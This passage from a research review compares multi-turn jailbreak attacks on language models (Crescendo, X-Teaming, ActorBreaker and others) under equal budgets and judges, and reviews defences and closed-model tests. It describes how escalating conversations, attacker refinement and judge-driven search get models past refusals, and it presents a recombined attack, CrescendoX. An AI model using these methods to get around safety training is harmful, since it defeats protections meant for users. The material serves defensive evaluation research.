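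These results don't settle whether Crescendo exploits a distinct weakness. Wei, Lee and Erichson measured the effective horizon of attacks whose last message may state the goal openly, and such a message can work alone. A Crescendo conversation may never name the goal, and in the swear-word example compliance dropped sharply without the opening message, which corresponds to a horizon of all three turns. Measuring the horizon of Crescendo conversations with serious goals would show whether that example is typical. If it is, the unnamed goal is still a plausible candidate for a distinct weakness, but the use of separate turns is not, because Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly the same internal states, and usually the same harmful answer, by pasting the whole exchange into one message.

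## The attacks compared under equal budgets and judges, 2026

By early 2026, most of the named escalation attacks had a paper in which they beat their rivals, and the papers' rankings contradicted one another. Each group had chosen its own turn and retry limits, judge, and versions of the competing attacks. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published MT-JailBench, which rebuilds five attacks in one program and runs them under the same limits. The five are Crescendo, Chain of Attack, the 2025 Foot-in-the-Door attack, X-Teaming, and ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack).

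### Five attacks built from the same parts

Zhang and colleagues describe each attack as a combination of five parts:

- The *strategy* (*π*) is the general plan for the conversation, such as a sequence of topics. A fixed strategy uses the same template every time, while for a dynamic one a language model invents a new plan for each goal.
- *Message generation* (*G*) turns the plan into messages. An offline generator writes them all before the conversation starts, and an online generator writes each one after reading the last reply.
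- The *evaluation function* (*E*) is the judge.
- *Refinement* (*U*) rewrites a message that didn't work.
- *Flow control* (*C*) decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

With *x* as the goal, *e*ₜ as the judge's result and *a*ₜ as the next action, a turn runs as follows:

*q*ₜ ~ *G*(*π*, *x*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *e*₁ … *e*ₜ₋₁),

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁),

*e*ₜ = *E*(*r*ₜ, *x*),

*a*ₜ = *C*(*H*ₜ, *e*ₜ).

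If the action is a retry, *U* rewrites *q*ₜ in the light of *e*ₜ. The five attacks fill these slots like this:

| Attack | Judge | Strategy | Message generation | Refinement | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Five-point score | Fixed | Online | Uses the target's reply | Retries after a refusal |
| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed | Offline | Uses the target's reply | Follows similarity to the goal |
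| ActorBreaker | Five-point score | Dynamic | Offline | Uses the target's reply | Retries after a refusal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Yes or no | Fixed | Offline | Inserts an intermediate request | Retries after a refusal |
| X-Teaming | Five-point score | Dynamic | Online | TextGrad | Advances only when the score improves |

Crescendo and ActorBreaker share three of the five parts, while Chain of Attack and X-Teaming share none. Crescendo and ActorBreaker have the same judge only because Zhang and colleagues changed Crescendo's when they rebuilt it. The original judge returned a yes or no and a percentage, and they replaced it with the five-point judge that ActorBreaker and X-Teaming use.

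This is the most direct evidence that the attacks share a structure. *SoK* describes a similar general loop and says that the methods it surveyed all spread a harmful goal over turns, conversations or sessions. But the five-part description is loose enough to fit attacks that don't escalate. PAIR, which revises a single prompt, fits it if the history stays empty. The judge and the flow control also only determine which messages the target receives, so two attacks can have the same structure and still exploit different weaknesses.

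### What the budget and the judge were worth

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They used Qwen 2.5 32B as the attacker model throughout, which removes a confounder from the earlier papers. Every conversation had at most five turns. Under the large budget, an attack could send the target up to 50 messages per goal, with ten strategies for X-Teaming and five actors for ActorBreaker. Under the small budget, it could send up to ten messages per goal, with one strategy, a few retries and no restarts.

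They also scored the results in two ways. The first used each attack's own judge. The second counted a success only if the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door and the five-point judge all agreed. The success rates on GPT-4o were as follows.

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
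| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

The budget mattered most for ActorBreaker, which lost more than half its successes when it had one actor instead of five. This agrees with the finding in *SoK* that extra starting points mainly raise the chance of finding a path that works. Crescendo did slightly better with the small budget, by five points, or eight goals. Fewer messages can't help an attack in themselves, so this gap gives a rough idea of how much the results vary from run to run.

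Crescendo's stability is less impressive than it looks, however, because it had no restarts under either budget, while ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost theirs under the small one. Crescendo's large budget only raised the limit on retries per message from three to ten. Russinovich and colleagues had given it ten independent runs per goal.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal among single-turn attacks. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception, which uses layers of fiction, by 32 percentage points. When both could produce at most five replies per goal, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut it from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

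The judge mattered most for Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. The combined effect of judge and budget was larger still on GPT-5, where Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% with its own judge and the large budget to 11.3% with three judges and the small one. Foot-in-the-Door's fell from 71.1% to 7.6%, and Crescendo's only from 24.1% to 18.3%. Part of the reason is that Chain of Attack's judge is instructed to count a reply as a success if it opens with a refusal but then offers related material. When Zhang and colleagues applied each judge separately, Chain of Attack's judge accepted fewer than half as many of Foot-in-the-Door's results as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did, although the two roughly agreed on the other attacks. They suspect that a judge written for one attack may overfit to it.

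The three-judge rule favors some attacks over others, though, because each attack stops once its own judge counts a reply as a success. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door use lenient judges, so they tend to stop before reaching a reply that all three judges would count. The other three attacks already use the five-point judge, which was generally the strictest, so they lose less when all three must agree. Even so, ActorBreaker lost a third of its successes on GPT-4o with the large budget.

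A later experiment by an overlapping group partly separates these effects. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran all five attacks on GPT-4o with the five-point judge and the same score-guided flow control.

| Attack | Success rate on GPT-4o, one judge and one flow control |
|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% |

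Chain of Attack recovered to second place, so early stopping or its flow control probably caused much of its drop in the benchmark. Foot-in-the-Door stayed last, so its stopping rule can't explain its low score. Its earlier lead seems to have come largely from its judge.

The five-point judge is strict only compared with the other two. *SEMA* reported a 96.0% success rate for its own attack on GPT-4.1 mini with the GPT judge that X-Teaming and ActorAttack use, but 79.9% with a different language-model judge. It also found that X-Teaming's success rate rose significantly on two targets if the attack's internal verdicts counted without a second evaluation, so the search had probably found some attempts that were wrongly judged successful.

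The measured success rate also depends on which model acts as the judge. Gong and colleagues ran X-Teaming against GPT-4o with a four-point judge and got success rates of 51.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, 59.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 65.2% with GPT-5.4. In MT-JailBench, all three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, which requiring them to agree would not catch. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a comparison can be invalid even if it uses the same judge for every attack, because the judge can be wrong more often about replies to one attack than about replies to another.

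### How far to trust the ranking

With three judges and the small budget, Crescendo, the oldest of the five, led on three of the four targets.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
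| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

It is uncertain whether Crescendo or X-Teaming is the stronger attack. Crescendo leads by 4 to 8 points on three related comparisons, but with 159 goals, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 60% is about 5.5 points. X-Teaming leads by about 7 points on GPT-5, where the standard error is nearly 5. Crescendo's three leads are mild evidence that it is at least as good. On GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the gap between these two attacks and the bottom two is far too large to be chance.

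The rebuilt attacks may also differ from the originals. On Llama 3 8B with a five-turn limit, Ren and colleagues found that ActorAttack beat Crescendo by 78% to 24%, but Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo won by 45.9% to 18.9%. Budgets and judges explain some of this difference, but probably not all. The rebuilt ActorBreaker reached 64.8% on GPT-4o with its own judge and five actors, whereas Ren and colleagues reported 84.5% with three. Either the rebuilt version is weaker or Qwen 2.5 32B is a poor attacker model for it. X-Teaming also fell short of its published 94.3%, but only by about six points, and the original used GPT-4o as its planner.

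The rebuilt Foot-in-the-Door attack seems close to the original. It reached an 86.8% success rate with its own judge, compared with the average of 91% that Weng and colleagues reported on their HarmBench requests. Its rate fell to 17.6% only when the other judges also had to agree.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that one success rate is incomplete without the spread of results across an attack's possible variants. That applies to this benchmark, which tests each attack in a single configuration per budget. Another reasonable configuration might change an attack's rank. The benchmark also omits GOAT, Tempest, single-turn attacks, and a baseline that simply repeats the request, so it doesn't show how the five attacks compare with these. All 159 goals come from one collection, so the ranking may not hold for other kinds of harm.

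### Which parts carry the success

To find out which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo on GPT-4o and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack, allowing 20 messages per goal. Replacing message generation substantially lowered the success rate, whichever attack the replacement came from. Changing refinement or flow control had more moderate effects.

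They suggest that online generation may be the reason, because Crescendo and X-Teaming, which took the top two places on every target in the table above, both write each message after reading the previous reply. Evidence from other papers is less favourable. *SEMA* reports very high success for an attacker that never sees a reply, and ActorAttack's prepared messages did nearly as well as its adaptive version. A cleaner experiment would run one generator with and without the replies.

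The swaps were also not quite fair to the other generators. Parts from different attacks don't fit together without changes, so Zhang and colleagues simplified the generators. ActorBreaker's used one actor, X-Teaming's used only its first strategy, and Chain of Attack's produced one series of messages instead of choosing among several. This removed most of the variety that was the main contribution of at least two of these attacks.

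In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues restored the variety by running the generators of Crescendo and X-Teaming up to 15 times per goal, dropping each goal once an attack succeeded. They gave both generators X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. X-Teaming used a different strategy from its list on each run, while Crescendo repeated one fixed strategy and varied only through a high sampling temperature. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming climbed more slowly, but they finished at about the same level.

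The similarity of the attack messages may explain this. The researchers scored how alike the messages from different runs were at the same turn, with higher scores meaning more alike. Against Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening messages were a little more varied than Crescendo's (0.756 against 0.784), but averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Conversations that start from different personas seem to converge as they approach the same goal. Rahman and colleagues had emphasized the diversity of X-Teaming's plans, and this result indicates that much of that diversity is lost before it reaches the target. Strategy lists may still help testers cover different kinds of conversation.

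### The recombined attack

Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and called the result CrescendoX. They ran CrescendoX, Crescendo and X-Teaming on 21 models with the same limits of five turns, 20 messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. They used only the five-point judge to determine success. Selected results follow, with the average for all 21 models calculated from their full table.

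| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Average of all 21 | 55.5% | 50.7% | 71.0% |

CrescendoX beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks it combines, on 19 of the 21 models, and lost to Crescendo on the two Claude models. It led by only one goal on Gemini 3 Pro, but its lead on other models was often large. These gains don't look like overfitting to GPT-4o, the model the researchers used to choose its parts, because CrescendoX beat X-Teaming there by only 2.5 points.

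This is real engineering progress by the standard of equal budgets, with two qualifications. First, equal numbers of messages to the target don't mean equal effort, as Nguyen and colleagues note about attacks that use auxiliary models. X-Teaming's refinement calls a language model three times for every rewrite, while Crescendo's just asks the attacker model for a new version. Second, CrescendoX keeps rewriting until the five-point judge's score goes up, and its success rate comes from the same judge. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the three-judge rate for these 21 models, so some of the gain may come from fitting the attack to that judge. They also had a stake in the result, because CrescendoX is their attack and its success supports their case for analysing attacks by their parts. This is less of a concern for the ranking of the original five attacks, none of which is theirs.

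### One weakness or a better search

A good method for rewriting failed messages should improve almost any attack, whatever weakness that attack exploits, so parts from different attacks may work together even if the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

Gong and colleagues propose a defence in which a small model rewrites each of the target's replies before the user sees it, keeping the meaning but making the reply look more harmful to an automated judge. The attacker's program then either stops after wrongly recording a success or chooses its next prompts using a misleading score. The defence cut average success across the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%, counting an attack as successful only if the target's final reply, before rewriting, was a real jailbreak. It also cut the success rates of two single-turn attacks, PAIR from 64.0% to 30.0% and Tree of Attacks with Pruning from 80.2%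 to 36.0%.

One defence stops all seven attacks, but this doesn't prove that they share a weakness, because the defence leaves the target model unchanged and interferes with the attackers' search. A person judging the replies directly would probably notice little difference, and Gong and colleagues expect the defence to fail against messages that an attacker has already perfected on another model. The attacks evidently all depend on an automated judge, from which we learn how they search but very little about what is wrong with the target.

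The Claude results are the benchmark's best sign that the attacks may not all exploit the same weakness. X-Teaming succeeded on five of 159 goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Crescendo succeeded on 49. CrescendoX, which has X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, still succeeded on 39, so those parts probably don't explain X-Teaming's low success rate. That leaves the way X-Teaming writes messages, which builds each conversation around a persona and a plan. These models may have learned to recognise that style, as with Claude v1.3 and role-play in 2023. If so, the attacks might still share an underlying weakness.

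Success rates alone can't show whether X-Teaming and Crescendo exploit the same weakness. It would help to know which of the 159 requests each attack succeeded on. If nearly all of X-Teaming's successes on GPT-5 were on requests where Crescendo also succeeded, the two would look like more and less effective ways of exploiting the same weakness. If each regularly succeeded on requests where the other never did, even after many runs, the case for separate weaknesses would be stronger.

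## Safety training and testing beyond the single turn, 2024 to 2026

Several groups have trained models, mostly small open ones, against one escalation attack and tested them on another. Their results are relevant to whether the attacks exploit the same weakness, and to the hypothesis that refusal training uses mostly single requests and carries over poorly to conversations.

### How many conversations safety training contains

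Ren and colleagues write that safety datasets focus mainly on single questions and answers, citing BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. BeaverTails has 333,000 question-and-answer pairs, by the count in *Defensive M2S* (2026). But HH-RLHF, the human-preference data that Anthropic released in 2022, does not fit the description, since it supplied most of the 268,403 multi-turn conversations that *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025) collected from 12 public sources.

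| Public dataset | Multi-turn conversations | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 235,508 | Chats that people rated for helpfulness or harmlessness |
| XGuard-Train | 30,126 | X-Teaming attacks with refusals inserted |
| SafeMTData | 2,273 | ActorAttack conversations |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 496 | Scale AI's human attacks |

The HH-RLHF figure counts each conversation twice, once with the reply a rater preferred and once with the one the rater rejected. About 73% of the total concerns helpfulness. The harmlessness part, where people tried to provoke bad replies, still has roughly 32,000 distinct conversations.

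Public safety data contains many conversations, but far fewer that start innocently, escalate over five or so turns and end in a refusal. Conversations across the 12 sources average 3.23 turns, compared with just over five in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train. Zhou and colleagues' early 2024 claim that training conversations tend to stay on one topic holds up better than the stronger claim that training includes no conversations.

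Public datasets are also a poor guide to what companies use. Anthropic trained on red-team conversations in 2022, and Meta's red-teamers were escalating gradually by 2024. Outside researchers who write that commercial models lack multi-turn safety training are inferring it from public data or the models' behavior.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It was discussing users in distress rather than attackers, but the statement carries some weight because OpenAI can inspect its own training data. The company didn't publish a figure for how much the safeguards weaken, or attribute the problem to a shortage of long conversations in training. The statement therefore supports the claim that refusals carry over imperfectly to long conversations, but isn't evidence for or against the claim that training included too few of them.

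### Training on escalating conversations

SafeMTData was one of the first datasets made to train models to resist multi-turn jailbreaks. It contains ActorAttack conversations in which a refusal replaces the first harmful reply. Ren and colleagues used it to train Llama 3 8B, either with circuit breakers or with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the refusals, and then ran ActorAttack again.

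| Training added to Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 500 multi-turn examples | 34% |
| Fine-tuning on all 1,680 multi-turn examples | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data | 16.5% |

Multi-turn training data cut the attack success rate against circuit breakers from 28.0% to 16.5%. But circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data did slightly better than fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations, which suggests that a lack of multi-turn examples was not the whole problem.

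The first 500 examples produced nearly all of the improvement, and another 1,180 added two points. That would fit competing objectives as the root cause, but it could equally mean that ActorAttack's conversations resemble one another and the model learns the pattern quickly.

After fine-tuning on all 1,680 examples, the model's score fell from 77.9 to 73.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 58.5 to 52.4 on a programming test. Its general knowledge was unaffected. Fine-tuning on 500 examples gave most of the protection, with losses in mathematics and programming about half as large. Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained model refused harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (2025) presents a defence intended to avoid such losses. It also takes its multi-turn conversations from SafeMTData, so more than one defence has been trained on data from the same attack.

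Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train in much the same way but on a larger scale. They ran X-Teaming on 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on general instruction data alone, on that data plus SafeMTData, and on that data plus 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations.

The X-Teaming paper gives two sets of results for its attack on Llama 3.1 8B. In the text, the attack succeeds 49.1% of the time after training on SafeMTData and 22.6% after training on XGuard-Train, but in the table the rates are 93.7% and 52.2%. The table marks the higher figures as coming from X-Teaming's largest configuration, but doesn't mark the 80.5% for the model trained without safety conversations, so the lower pair is probably the fair comparison with that baseline. Still, the higher pair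 shows that a model trained on 14,000 X-Teaming conversations gave in on about half the goals when the attacker had a bigger budget.

Training on XGuard-Train barely changed Llama 3.1's general abilities, but it lowered Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 0.70 to 0.63. SafeMTData lowered it to 0.33. A harder mathematics test showed no such fall, so the 0.33 may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. Neither dataset reduced single-turn jailbreaks much. On one benchmark of adversarial prompts, Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies 25.8% of the time without safety conversations, 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train.

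#### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Training on SafeMTData or XGuard-Train teaches a model to refuse at the point where the harm appears. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too late, because harm accumulates over a conversation. Their method trains an attacker model and a target model against each other for three rounds. In each round, the attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns, and the target also answers 1,000 harmless prompts so that it stays useful.

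At a given turn the target produces two alternative replies, *r* and *r*′. The program continues the conversation from each of them to the end and scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, which gives *R* and *R*′. Training then reduces

[ (1/*η*) · (ℓ(*r*) − ℓ(*r*′)) − (*R* − *R*′) ]²,

where ℓ(*r*) is the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since the last round, and *η* controls how far the model may move at once. If the conversation that followed *r* ended better than the one that followed *r*′, the training makes *r* more likely. An innocent-looking reply can lose ground because of what it later made possible. SEMA's attacker learns from final outcomes in a similar way, so the method brings the same credit-assignment problem to the defender's side, though playing out both replies reduces it.

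After three rounds, the success rate of the method's own attacker fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr 7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama 2 7B. The target had trained against that attacker, so these were the easiest tests in the paper. Zephyr's rate of harmful replies to plain single-turn requests also fell, from 24.5% to 11.5%, while its scores on two tests of general helpfulness barely changed.

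It is unclear whether the method increases needless refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. In their main table, the score improved from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama 2, but their text reports a 5.62% increase in needless refusals. The two results can't both describe the same measurement, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

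The MTSA paper also reports results for the same two models trained with two older methods. MART generates single-turn attacks (the "multi-round" in its full name refers to rounds of training), while HARM uses conversations. Against MTSA's attacker, the MART version of Zephyr failed on 48.5% of goals and the HARM version on 52.5%. On Llama 2 the figures were 36.5% and 39.0%. Single-turn training therefore gave about as much protection as training on conversations, and both gave much less than MTSA. How the training used the data seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the data had several turns. *TRACE* (2026) takes this further by training only on single-turn examples and then testing against multi-turn attacks.

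### Whether protection transfers between attacks

The table below lists the experiments in which a model was trained on conversations from one attack and then tested against another. It gives attack success rates before and after training. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen, "before" means the version trained with general instruction data only.

| Training conversations | Target | Same attack | Different attack |
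|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Llama 3 8B | 79.0% → 21.4% | X-Teaming: 85.5% → 91.8% |
| ActorAttack | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% → 8.9% | X-Teaming: 80.5% → 49.1% |
| ActorAttack | Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4% → 8.8% | X-Teaming: 79.2% → 77.4% |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% → 22.6% | ActorAttack: 44.0% → 18.9% |
| X-Teaming | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.2% → 40.9% | ActorAttack: 21.4% → 18.2% |
| MTSA's attacker | Zephyr 7B | 74.5% → 23.5% | ActorAttack: 43.5% → 12.5% |
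| MTSA's attacker | Zephyr 7B | 74.5% → 23.5% | RED QUEEN: 57.5% → 19.5% |

Training always helped against the attack that supplied the training conversations. Whether it helped against a different attack depended on the model. Protection carried over in both directions on Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly at all on Qwen with the same data and settings. The percentages suggest that the test used 159 goals, in which case the drop from 21.4% to 18.2% is a difference of five goals.

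These results fit better with each dataset teaching a model to recognise a style of conversation, and some models generalising from that style more than others, than with a single weakness that training either repairs or doesn't. X-Teaming also has a much larger message budget than ActorAttack, so partial protection can stop ActorAttack but still fail against X-Teaming's repeated attempts. A larger budget makes an attack a harder test of transfer, and the two worst results in the last column are among its three X-Teaming results.

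MTSA has the best transfer. In relative terms, attack success fell by 71% on ActorAttack and 66% on RED QUEEN, close to the 68% fall on MTSA's own attacker. These results are limited evidence that the three attacks exploit the same weakness and that the training fixed much of it. Guo and colleagues wrote their attacker's examples by sorting existing multi-turn attacks into four types, and they knew of both ActorAttack and RED QUEEN, so the attacks they call out-of-domain were partly represented in training. Zephyr also started with weak safeguards and refused more harmful requests of all kinds after training, including single-turn ones. A general rise in caution would produce much the same pattern.

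*MUSE* (2025) offers some independent support. It generates training conversations with a tree search on Llama 3 8B, and the resulting defence also reduced the success of Chain of Attack and ActorAttack. The reported gain is up to 24% over a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse replies.

A comparison across papers suggests the opposite. Circuit breakers trained on single-turn data cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 8B by 50 points, but cut Crescendo's by only ten in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. The papers used different judges and budgets, but those differences don't explain the gap. The ActorAttack figure counts a success in any of three attempts, while the Crescendo figure is for single runs, so Crescendo's success rate per goal would be even higher with three attempts. Circuit breakers largely stop ActorAttack but barely slow Crescendo, which is some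 evidence that Crescendo uses a weakness ActorAttack doesn't, and the unnamed goal is the obvious candidate.

Nobody in this group of papers ran the direct test, which is to train a model on Crescendo conversations and test it against the other attacks. In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues found that training on ActorAttack conversations also lowered Crescendo's success rate, but that rate was only 24% on that model before the training. Their later version reports a 60% success rate for Crescendo on Llama 3 8B in its main comparison, and reports the effect of training only against ActorAttack.

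Most of these defences were also tested against attacks that could adapt only within limits, and some against attacks that could not adapt at all. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tests its defence on recorded attack scripts and notes that adaptive attackers remain an open problem. A script written for one model can't adjust when a newly trained model answers differently, so replayed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. The paper also warns against using a safety classifier as the reward in training, because the model then learns the classifier's mistakes, and the evaluation may make the same ones.

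### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A developer can add a separate check without changing the model. The simplest check judges each message separately, and Crescendo and ActorAttack are designed to pass it. A conversation-level classifier also reads the earlier turns, and judges either whether the whole exchange is heading towards harm or whether the newest message is harmful in context.

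Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine several such judgments. At turn *t*, a language model rates the newest message from 1 (harmless) to 5 and calls the rating *R*ₜ. A second check reads the conversation for signs of a build-up, and a third asks whether the last reply might help someone do harm. The risk score is

*F*ₜ = *R*ₜ + (1 − (*R*ₜ − 1)/4) · √(*α J*ₕ² + *β J*ᵣ²),

where *J*ₕ and *J*ᵣ take a fixed positive value if the history check or the reply check raised an alarm at the previous turn, and are zero otherwise. The term in brackets is 1 for a message rated 1 and 0 for a message rated 5. History therefore counts most when the message looks innocent, which is when it's needed. If the score keeps rising over consecutive turns, the system adds a penalty. Depending on the total, the model answers normally, answers under safety instructions, or refuses, and after one refusal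 it refuses everything else in that conversation.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied two defences designed for single messages, PROACT and SAGE, separately at every turn. The table shows attack success on HarmBench requests and, in the last column, the rate of needless refusals on XSTest.

| Target | Defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
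| | PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| | SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| | THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| | PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| | SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| | THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Without a defence, X-Teaming and Tempest look about equally dangerous. Checking each message by itself stops nearly all Tempest attacks but leaves X-Teaming with much of its success. SAGE's 17.5% on Llama is an exception, but it has no practical value because the defended model also refused almost every harmless question. The Tempest result agrees with Young's replication, where Tempest often succeeded with a single disguised message. So Tempest mostly exploits weaknesses that single-turn jailbreaks also exploit, at least on these models, while X-Teaming gains something from spreading the attack over several turns.

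THRD's low rate of needless refusals was measured on XSTest, whose single questions don't test the parts of the system that read the conversation history. False alarms are most likely to hurt people who have long, legitimate conversations on dark subjects, such as novelists or nurses, because a single one would make the system refuse for the rest of the conversation. An attacker, meanwhile, can avoid the permanent refusal by starting a new conversation.

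*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, a system that extracts the people, things and actions mentioned in the user's messages and links them in a graph, so that a classifier can connect an innocent last question to a suspicious word several turns earlier. G-Guard also looks up the most similar single request in a labelled collection and adds it to the graph. Huang and colleagues report that it beat Llama Guard 3 and another moderation model on every dataset they tested.

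However, all of its test conversations came from ActorAttack. The graph leaves out the model's replies, which may be the only place harmful material appears in a Crescendo conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe results also suggest that a classifier needs both sides of the conversation.

*Defensive M2S* uses flattening for defense by training moderation models on conversations compressed into a shorter form. If flattening preserves what makes an attack work, it should also preserve the signs a moderation model needs to detect it.

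### Paired tests of closed models

Safety tests, like training data, have favored single messages. HarmBench uses them, and so does AILuminate, an industry benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, published in May 2026, Conley and Chang of Cisco report results for 15 commercial models under both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They used 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model.

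| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The columns differ by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, and a buyer who looked only at the single-turn column would rate GPT-5.4 level with Claude Opus 4.5. The report makes a good case that one number isn't enough for choosing between products.

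The report gives much less information about why the numbers differ. Its multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of goals reached, which would probably be higher. There were 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or 4.8 per conversation. That is close to one attack for each of the report's five strategies, so a "conversation" may be one goal that the testers approached in several ways. The report doesn't specify the turn limit, attacker model or judge, and Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them.

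The number of tries alone could account for a good deal. If every single-turn prompt had the same 2.74% chance against GPT-5.4, and attempts were independent, the number needed to reach 24.68% would be

ln(1 − 0.2468) / ln(1 − 0.0274) ≈ 10.

The same calculation gives five to seven attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning. Real attempts aren't independent, and *SoK* found that repeating a request gains little, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But without knowing the turn limit, no one can calculate how much of the rise comes from repetition.

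Amazon's three Nova models showed the reverse, with multi-turn attacks succeeding less often than single-turn ones. Extra turns alone can't cause this, because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single message. The most likely reason is that the two columns use different test material. The single-turn prompts include many disguises and paraphrases, which Cisco's team selected partly for their high success rates, and the Nova models seem especially weak against these. The results are paired by model, not by goal, so the difference between the columns mixes the effect of turns with the effect of the test material.

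Cisco also sells a product, AI Defense, that guards models with protections outside the model itself. In its summary of the report, Cisco concludes that if no model is safe under repeated attack, security has to move outside the model, and it mentions the product in the same passage. Cisco also cites its earlier study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks, and 92.78% of the time on Mistral Large-2. It calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". Cisco has a commercial interest in its conclusion, and the results for the three Nova models fit it poorly, though even the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.9%, leaves real risk.

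Gradual escalation was the least effective of the five strategies. Across all the models, attacks that Conley and Chang label Crescendo succeeded 20.0% of the time, while role-play, the most effective strategy, succeeded 29.9% of the time. The other three strategies were reframing a refusal, misleading the model about context, and splitting up the request. A high multi-turn success rate in this report therefore does not measure how well escalation works, and a model can have a high rate without being especially vulnerable to escalation.

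Turning reasoning on in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the multi-turn rate and cut the single-turn rate by less than a third. This is the most useful comparison for finding the cause. Conley and Chang describe the two settings as the same model with one option changed, which would make the comparison cleaner than the one between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. If so, the model already had some ability to notice where a conversation was going and didn't use it when it answered immediately. More escalating conversations in the training data might teach it to use that ability sooner.
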